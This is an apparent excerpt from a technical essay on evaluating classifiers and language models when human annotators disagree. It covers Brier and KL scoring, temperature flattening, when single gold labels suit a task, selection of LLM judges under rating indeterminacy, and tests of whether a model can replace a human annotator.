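The direction of a model's errors can also help distinguish a regression from a scoring artifact. In the study by Bazaid and Zubiaga, GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher F1 than the fine-tuned models, but it called far too many comments sexist, and these false positives made up 71% to 86% of its errors. They included 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that both fine-tuned models had classified correctly. All three annotators had called 23 of those comments not sexist, so the model was applying a different threshold from the annotators even on clear comments, rather than only siding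 with a minority on contested ones.

At least three different large models could have produced the scores in the example:

- A **well-matched** model is 97% confident in its answers on the unanimous items and 60% confident on the contested ones.
- An **overconfident** model is 95% confident on every item.
- A **hedging** model is 83% confident on every item.

Each of them gets 679 unanimous items and 174 contested items right. The small model assigns 95% probability to its chosen label on every item. In all four models, the remaining probability goes to the other plausible label.

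### Rescoring against a majority and against individuals

Replacing the old gold labels with the 100-person majority shows how many points the large, well-matched model lost because small panels sometimes chose the less popular label. With 60/40 splits, a panel of five does this 32% of the time, or on about 96 of the 300 contested items. Suppose the small model matched the panel's label on 45 of those 96 items and the large model on 18. Then 27 of the 36 points the large model lost on contested items came from items where the panel disagreed with the wider population.

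The small model scores 72% on the contested items against the 100-person majority and the well-matched model scores 78%, which reverses their order. Suppose the overconfident and hedging models score 58% whichever labels are used. The old panel's labels then don't explain their lower scores.

The majority label still can't measure how well the probabilities fit the split. Measuring that requires a strictly proper score against the ratings of individual people who did not help set the gold labels, choose the contested items or adjust either model. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a study of cyberbullying on Instagram. Five people had rated the severity of each comment, and the researchers withheld one of the five ratings during training and adjustment, then scored the models against it.

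The next table gives expected results for the example. The lowest possible Brier loss is 0.480 on the contested items and 0 on the unanimous ones.

| Model | Agreement with the 100-person majority, contested | Brier loss, contested | Brier loss, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72% | 0.826 | 0.095 |
| Large, well-matched | 78% | 0.498 | 0.058 |
| Large, overconfident | 58% | 0.876 | 0.059 |
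| Large, hedging | 58% | 0.697 | 0.097 |

The well-matched model beats the small one in both comparisons, so its lower accuracy on the old labels is an artifact. The overconfident model loses both comparisons on the contested items, which is a real regression. Its Brier loss over the whole test is still slightly lower than the small model's (0.304 against 0.314) because it does better on the unanimous items. Scoring the two groups separately reveals the regression. The hedging model's result is mixed, with worse answers but a lower loss.

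A real experiment produced much the same pattern as the well-matched model, though it changed the training data rather than the model's size. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained one version of RoBERTa on the usual NLI data, with one label per item, and another in which 1,000 ChaosNLI items with ten labels each replaced 10,000 of the single-label items. They tested both on 500 other items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI.

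| Measure | Single labels only | With some ten-label items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old gold labels | 67.0% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy on the 100-person majority | 60.4% | 69.0% |
| KL divergence from people (lower is better) | 0.799 | 0.179 |

The version that matched people better got 12 fewer items right by the old labels and 43 more right by the new ones. The drop could be chance, but if it is real, it is probably a scoring artifact. However, the ten-label items came from the same pool of annotators as the new test labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning that pool's habits. The original version had a similar advantage on the old labels.

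On the SNLI part, the extra labels raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the old gold labels and 3 points on the new ones. So a model can match people better without losing accuracy, even on the old labels.

### Flattening the small model

A model can match people better on average just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about which items people disagree on. One test for this is to flatten the small model's probabilities by the same temperature on every item and compare it with the large model again. The temperature should be chosen using separate items. With two labels, flattening doesn't change the model's answers or its ranking of items by confidence.

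In the example, a temperature of about 1.9, close to the best single value for the whole test, lowers the small model's confidence from 95% to 83%. Its Brier loss on the contested items falls from 0.826 to 0.660, which is better than the hedging model's 0.697, so the hedging model's apparent advantage came entirely from its lower confidence. The well-matched model still scores clearly better, at 0.498, which means its predictions contain information about disagreement that the small model's predictions lack.

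Zhang and colleagues flattened RoBERTa's predictions, using a temperature that made the model about as uncertain on average as people were. This alone cut KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and from 0.799 to 0.324 on the MNLI part, without changing accuracy. But the flattened model wasn't confident on any item, even those people found easy. Training on items with ten labels reduced the divergence further, to 0.203 and 0.179, and produced a realistic mixture of confident and uncertain predictions.

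Flattening can also produce combinations of labels that people rarely choose. People who disagree about an NLI item usually split between neutral and one of the other two labels. The less likely of entailment and contradiction received 3% of human votes on average. Smoothing, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the top label to all the labels equally, raised the model's average probability for the less likely of the two from 2% to 6%.

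Bisharat and colleagues found a similar effect in their cyberbullying data. They trained a model on majority labels and measured the squared distance between its probabilities and the annotators' label shares. Applying a single temperature, fitted without the label shares, reduced the distance from 0.294 to 0.182. Training the model on the label shares and adjusting it afterwards brought the distance to 0.137, so flattening the probabilities provided most of the improvement. Temperature also provided most of the best method's gain on an irony dataset and an abuse dataset.

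Their results for different kinds of comments are easy to misread. They report Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments and 0.06 to 0.07 on comments where people split three to two. Their appendix defines the Brier score as a sum of squared differences, so lower is better, and the models did worst where people agreed. Later in the paper, they mistakenly state that the scores were worst on the comments that divided people most.

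Low confidence on every comment produces a low loss where people disagree and a high loss where they agree. Suppose a model gives three severity levels the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on every comment. Its loss is 0.02 on comments where people split 60/40 between the first two levels, and 0.42 on comments where everyone chooses the first.

Such a model treats every comment as contested, so it only seems to recognize the ones that are. Bisharat and colleagues tested how well a model's uncertainty could identify the comments people disagreed about. The uncertainty scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

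Bazaid and Zubiaga found the same trade-off when they trained on soft labels. In their dataset, three native speakers labeled each of 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In eight comparisons, soft labels moved a model closer to the annotators on contested comments seven times and further from them on unanimous comments six times. None of the models reliably identified the contested comments. The best scored 0.672 on the same scale, while a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 0.586 on the same comments. The measured distances between models and annotators are somewhat uncertain, because the study used Manhattan distance with only three annotators per comment.

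Two other measures can expose a model that hedges everywhere. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, used them on tweets that may contain an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. One is a rank-based version of entropy correlation. The other is the difference between the model's average probability of "yes" on tweets where everyone said yes and on tweets where everyone said no. A model that always reports one half shows no difference between these two groups and cannot rank contested tweets above clear ones.

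Pastor and Oostdijk also built a model that predicts the number of "yes" votes. Compared with a model trained on vote shares, it raised the rank correlation from 0.172 to 0.282 and the difference in average probability from 0.188 to 0.286. F1 hardly changed, at 0.671 and 0.675, so F1 alone would not have shown the improvement.

### Using people as the standard

The last check treats people as if they were another model. With 100 labels per item, it randomly splits the annotators into two groups of 50 and scores one group's label shares as predictions of the other group's individual labels. On the contested items in the example, the expected Brier loss is 0.490, just below the well-matched model's 0.498. That model is therefore almost as good as 50 people at predicting how someone else would label these items. However, its errors on 21 unanimous items are real mistakes.

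Scoring a group of people on the old gold labels is also useful. Zhang and colleagues give such figures for the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, taken from the dataset's original paper. Estimated human accuracy was 66.0% on the old gold labels, slightly below the best model's 67.4%. On the new majority labels, human accuracy was 86.0% and the model's was 63.5%. A low score on the old labels is weak evidence of lost ability, but the 22.5-point gap on the new labels, which did not appear on the old ones, shows that the models also had real shortcomings.

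Estimates of the human limit are much less certain when there are only a few annotators. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, where comments average 3.41 annotators. Even the best possible model will sometimes be wrong when scored against one randomly chosen person, and Inoshita estimated how much of an existing classifier's error is unavoidable for this reason.

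To avoid using the same labels twice, Inoshita divided each comment's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring the classifier. The classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time when the emotions were grouped into seven categories. In the most cautious analysis, at least about 33% of its error was unavoidable. Other estimation methods gave shares from 38% to 103%.

A share above 100% would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible score. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate is too high or that the classifier has seen the test labels, not as evidence of superhuman ability. The range is so wide because it is hard to tell from a few votes how people would split. If a population splits 70/30, three randomly chosen people will all agree 37% of the time, so raw vote shares make people look more united than they are. Methods that correct for this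 rely on assumptions about the missing votes, and different assumptions give different limits. Some of the disagreement may also be annotator error.

The human limit that Bisharat and colleagues use has the same bias. They estimate that even a perfect model would have a squared distance of 0.069 from five sampled labels, but they calculate this from the observed vote shares, which understate disagreement. The usual correction for five labels multiplies the estimate by 5/4, which gives about 0.086. Their best model, at 0.136, is therefore somewhat closer to the limit than they report.

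### Mixed verdicts

A model can become worse at predicting the majority and still agree with more people. In the example, the overconfident model chooses the less popular label more often than the small model does, but this only slightly reduces its agreement with individual people, because 40% of them choose that label too. Over the whole test, a randomly chosen person would agree with the overconfident model 83.4% of the time and with the small model 82.8% of the time. The model has improved on clear items and regressed on contested ones, so a single verdict would leave out one of these changes.

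Sometimes whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which labels are used to score it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI with a budget of only 15,000 labels. Giving some items ten labels lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 62.4% on the old gold labels, but raised it from 65.6% to 67.4% on the majority labels from 100 annotators. The drop therefore comes from scoring against the old labels.

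The probabilities give a less clear result. The table compares the model trained on single labels, the same model after smoothing, and the model trained partly on items with ten labels each.

| Measure (lower is better) | Single labels | Single labels, smoothed | With ten-label items |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.534 | 0.412 | 0.336 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.264 | 0.256 | 0.293 |

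The model trained with ten-label items matched people best by KL divergence, even after smoothing had removed some of the competing model's overconfidence. It was the worst of the three by Jensen–Shannon distance. The new labels made it better at choosing the majority's answer, but it now overstated how much people disagreed, with an average entropy of 0.985, compared with 0.563 for people. KL divergence favours a model that is too uncertain over one that is too confident.

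## When one label is the right standard

A model that matches people's judgments more closely is better only if its users want that match. The checks for telling a regression from a scoring artifact largely assume that they do. This assumption is the fourth premise of the claim, and it can hold for some test items and not others.

### Predicting, judging and reporting

A developer who gives a model an item and a list of labels may want it to predict what people would say, to judge what is right, or to report that people disagree. The right answer can depend on the task, even when the soft label is the same.

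Suppose 100 people judge three items and split 60 to 40 on each. The statement "Antibiotics cure the common cold" is false, because antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, but 40 people call it true. The remark "You're being ridiculous" offends 40 people. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", 40 people take "study" to mean an investigation, and 60 take it to mean the written report. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) discuss this last sentence in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, but the numbers here are invented.

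| Item | What people would say | What is right | "People differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and colds | 40% would say true | False | Correct about opinion, misleading about medicine |
| "You're being ridiculous" | 40% would call it offensive | Depends on the definition of "offensive" | A good answer if no definition applies |
| "The study focuses on ..." | 40% would choose the investigation | Open until the reader sees more text | A good answer until then |

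On the antibiotics item, a model minimizes its expected Brier loss against randomly chosen people by giving "true" a probability of 0.40. But a patient would be better served by a model that gives it a probability near zero. If 60 people believed the myth instead of 40, a model that matched people perfectly would give the wrong answer. A larger model that moved closer to people's answers on such items would be worse.

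The other two items are unclear for different reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous when there isn't enough context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept. More context can resolve ambiguity. For example, the sentence after the one about the microbe mentions "the report", and three lexicographers who read the passage all chose the written document. But some texts, like the one about the park named after Corbett, have no further context, so any single label would be arbitrary. A definition can reduce vagueness, for example by stating whether mocking an argument counts as insulting the person.

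### The case for a single label

The case for a single label is strongest when a question has a correct answer regardless of what people think. If many people hold a false belief about medicine, a test that rewards a model for reproducing that belief measures its knowledge of public opinion rather than of medicine.

A written policy can also settle a case. If a platform forbids attacks on protected groups and lists those groups, its moderators have to apply the list even to posts they personally find harmless or hateful. Users can read the rule and appeal a decision that breaks it. DeepSeek-R1's strict reading of the guidelines for the Gab posts may therefore be the correct way to apply the policy, even if DeepSeek-V3's allowance for different readers predicts annotators better.

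Experts can rightly overrule a crowd when they have training or evidence that the crowd lacks. A radiologist knows more than most people about what a shadow on an X-ray means, but has no special authority on whether a remark is insulting. Even within their field, experts often disagree, as Jha's experts did about AI responses.

The last argument is practical, since a moderator has to either hide a comment or leave it up. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *ALTRA-TEST* that most uses of human labels need one target per item, so what matters is the signal annotators share.

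Having to act is a reason to make a single decision, but not necessarily to use a single gold label. Suppose 45% of people would find one comment offensive and 5% would find another offensive. Both have the majority label "not offensive". A platform that hides comments when at least 30% of people object should hide only the first, but it can't tell the two apart from their majority labels. Courts show how to make one decision and still record disagreement. As Xu and colleagues point out, judges who can't agree issue a binding ruling by majority vote but also publish their dissents.

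### Correcting gold labels and keeping the votes

The study by Philippov and colleagues is a careful defence of single labels. Their task is word sense disambiguation, in which a system chooses the meaning of a word in a sentence from the senses listed in WordNet, a large lexical database. They started from a test set of 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once.

Eight versions of GPT-5.5 first screened the test for suspicious labels. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the 363 items whose labels at least six versions disputed. The lexicographers worked separately and did not know which sense was the existing label or which the models had chosen. They could also answer that no listed sense was right. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the gold label. Otherwise the item was removed from the test.

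This procedure changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. In one corrected item, talks had gone on "for the past week", and the old label was the sense of "week" that means seven days starting on a Sunday. All three lexicographers preferred the sense that covers any seven days. Labeling mistakes like this matter because the best systems now make so few errors. The top model scored 95.6% on the corrected test, which leaves about 214 errors, almost the same as the number of changed labels.

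Training results also suggest that many of the old labels were mistakes. Philippov and colleagues had frontier models relabel SemCor, the text collection on which older word-sense systems are usually trained, and retrained three of those systems on the new labels with no other change. The systems scored several points higher on test sets that had not been relabelled. If the new labels had differed from the old ones only as a matter of taste, they would probably not have raised those scores.

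The corrected labels give language models an advantage over people, however. A label could change only where models had disputed it, so every correction moved towards a reading that some model preferred. Nobody checked the items where the models shared an error with the old label. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and note that the GPT-5.5 family, which did the flagging, does not lead on the disputed items. The interface also highlighted senses that the old label or the automated systems favoured, without identifying the source, which may have influenced the lexicographers.

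The panel was also small, which is a common problem. On 183 of the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, only two of the three lexicographers agreed, so three others might have chosen differently on some of them. The lexicographers' agreement on the reviewed items was 0.537 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Philippov and colleagues therefore released every lexicographer's choice and written reasons along with the final labels. Anyone can check a correction or score a model against the three separate opinions.

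They also tried merging senses that WordNet separates too finely. For example, WordNet gives "however" one sense for a concession and another for a contrast, and readers don't reliably tell them apart. The lexicographers agreed more and the models were more accurate under all four coarser sets of senses. On the hard items, the best model scored significantly below the experts with the fine senses, but was statistically equivalent to them under three of the four coarser sets. Some disagreement is a fault of the list of labels, and then merging two labels is better than choosing between them or training a model to predict the split.

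### The case for keeping the spread

A majority can outvote the people most affected. In *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein raise this problem for hate speech, where the group a post targets may be a small share of the annotators.

Suppose the target group is 10% of the population, and a post offends 90% of its members but only 20% of everyone else. Overall, the post offends 27% of people, so the majority label is "not offensive". A random panel of five has no member of the group 59% of the time, and a majority of the panel calls the post offensive only about 13% of the time.

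Scoring models against the whole distribution doesn't solve this. A model that matches the population perfectly will predict 27%, the same figure it would predict for a post that mildly annoys a quarter of every group. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need labels from the target group and a separate score for predicting them. Xu and colleagues suggest one such measure, "minority regret", which is how much worse a minority group does with a given model than with the one that suits it best.

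Xu and colleagues also argue more broadly that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because language models increasingly influence how people decide and what they believe. Researchers first treated disagreement as noise to remove, and later as a signal that can make models more accurate or robust. The second view gives developers no reason to keep minority opinions once those opinions stop improving performance. Xu and colleagues are especially concerned about the data used to teach models which answers people prefer, and they cite an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

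This is a good argument for releasing individual labels and for recruiting annotators who reflect the population a model will serve. Its implications for scoring are less clear. Xu and colleagues value legitimate disagreement but not mistakes, so anyone applying their principle has to separate the two, which they accept is a practical challenge. The principle has little force for the antibiotics item, because people who believe the myth want to get well as much as everyone else, so their answer expresses a false belief rather than a different value.

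### Choosing an AI judge

The choice of label affects which language model developers select to judge the output of other systems. They usually choose the one that agrees most often with people's majority labels. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a forced choice from a response set, in which a rater marks every reasonable answer, and this distinction explains how the usual method can go wrong.

Suppose a platform hides a comment if at least half of people would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. On 60 of 100 comments, everyone accepts only "not toxic". On the other 40, everyone accepts both labels, but 70% pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. The majority label is therefore "not toxic" on all 100 comments.

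Judge A answers "not toxic" every time and never accepts the alternative. Judge B agrees with people on the 60 clear comments and, like them, accepts both answers on the other 40. When it has to choose one answer for those 40, it picks "toxic". Judge A therefore agrees with all 100 majority labels and Judge B with only 60, so the developer selects Judge A. But under the platform's own rule, those 40 comments should be hidden. Judge A hides none of them, so it makes the right decision on only 60 comments, while Judge B is right on all 100.

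Replacing the majority label with the soft label doesn't help in this example. On the 40 disputed comments, the human share for "toxic" is 0.3. Judge A reports 0 and Judge B reports 1, so Judge A is still closer. Neither label contains the missing information, which is what raters would have accepted.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their study. The standard method selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

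That figure is the worst case. To calculate it, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume, as in their toxicity experiment, how often raters would also have accepted the option they didn't pick. This time they varied the rate over the range they had measured in the models. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, for example, the rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The comparison also treats response sets as the right basis for decisions. A platform that wanted to hide only the comments most people would call toxic in a forced choice would be right to select Judge A.

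Their remedies take little extra work. Test designers can add an option such as "maybe" and explain when to use it, or ask raters to mark every reasonable answer. When forced choices had already been collected, about 100 extra ratings of both kinds were enough to select judges almost as well as full information would. Without response sets, the best available measure was KL divergence with the human shares as the reference. It performed similarly to their own method until the assumed rate reached about 0.2 to 0.3, so keeping the spread of forced choices usually helps, even though it can't recover all the information.

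### Replacing an annotator

Omar and colleagues test whether a language model can replace one human annotator. Their AltRA-Test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

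The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. The higher figure is somewhat generous because up to five attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck.

On CIFAR-10H, where each photograph has a known correct label, the verdicts mostly matched accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But on questions without an independent answer, a model can pass by making the same mistakes as people. A model that repeated the myth about antibiotics as often as people do could replace an annotator without lowering agreement.

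The test also favours models that don't reflect human disagreement. On an item that splits 60/40, two random people agree 52% of the time. A model that samples its label from the human distribution leaves agreement in the mixed panel at 52%, while a model that always gives the majority label raises it to about 57% (before any correction for chance). Both could pass, but Omar and colleagues recommend comparing models by the agreement of the mixed panel, which ranks the second model higher. For studies of disagreement, they offer a version of the test that also fails a model if it raises agreement too much.

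They also suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed when the panels came from all the annotators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When Omar and colleagues tested the models in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

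A failure means only that the data did not show the model to be good enough, so noise may explain some of these failures. Human agreement on DICES-350 was also just 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. Still, the result shows how a model can seem an acceptable substitute for the annotators overall without being one for every group.

### Matching the score to the use

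Test designers need to decide what a model is for before they collect labels, because the best model for one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

| Use | Labels to collect | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions of fact | Answers checked against evidence | Accuracy, with Brier loss for the model's confidence |
| Apply a written policy | Trained reviewers' decisions and reasons | Accuracy, with split decisions reported separately |
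| Predict one person's answer | Answers from randomly chosen members of the population | Brier or log loss against each person |
| Estimate how a group divides | Several labels per item from that group | Squared distance, corrected for panel size |
| Act when enough people object | Every answer each rater finds reasonable | Share of decisions that match people's at the chosen threshold |
| Estimate how common a problem is | Every answer each rater finds reasonable | Error in the estimated share of items |
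| Recognise unclear text | Every answer each rater finds reasonable | Squared distance from the share of raters who accept each answer |
| Replace a human annotator | At least three labels per item | AltRA-Test, run separately for each group that matters |

When a model is used to act on objections or to count problems, the threshold is a policy choice. In Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of raters call it toxic, but a children's website might reasonably choose 10%. A model should be scored at the threshold its users will apply.
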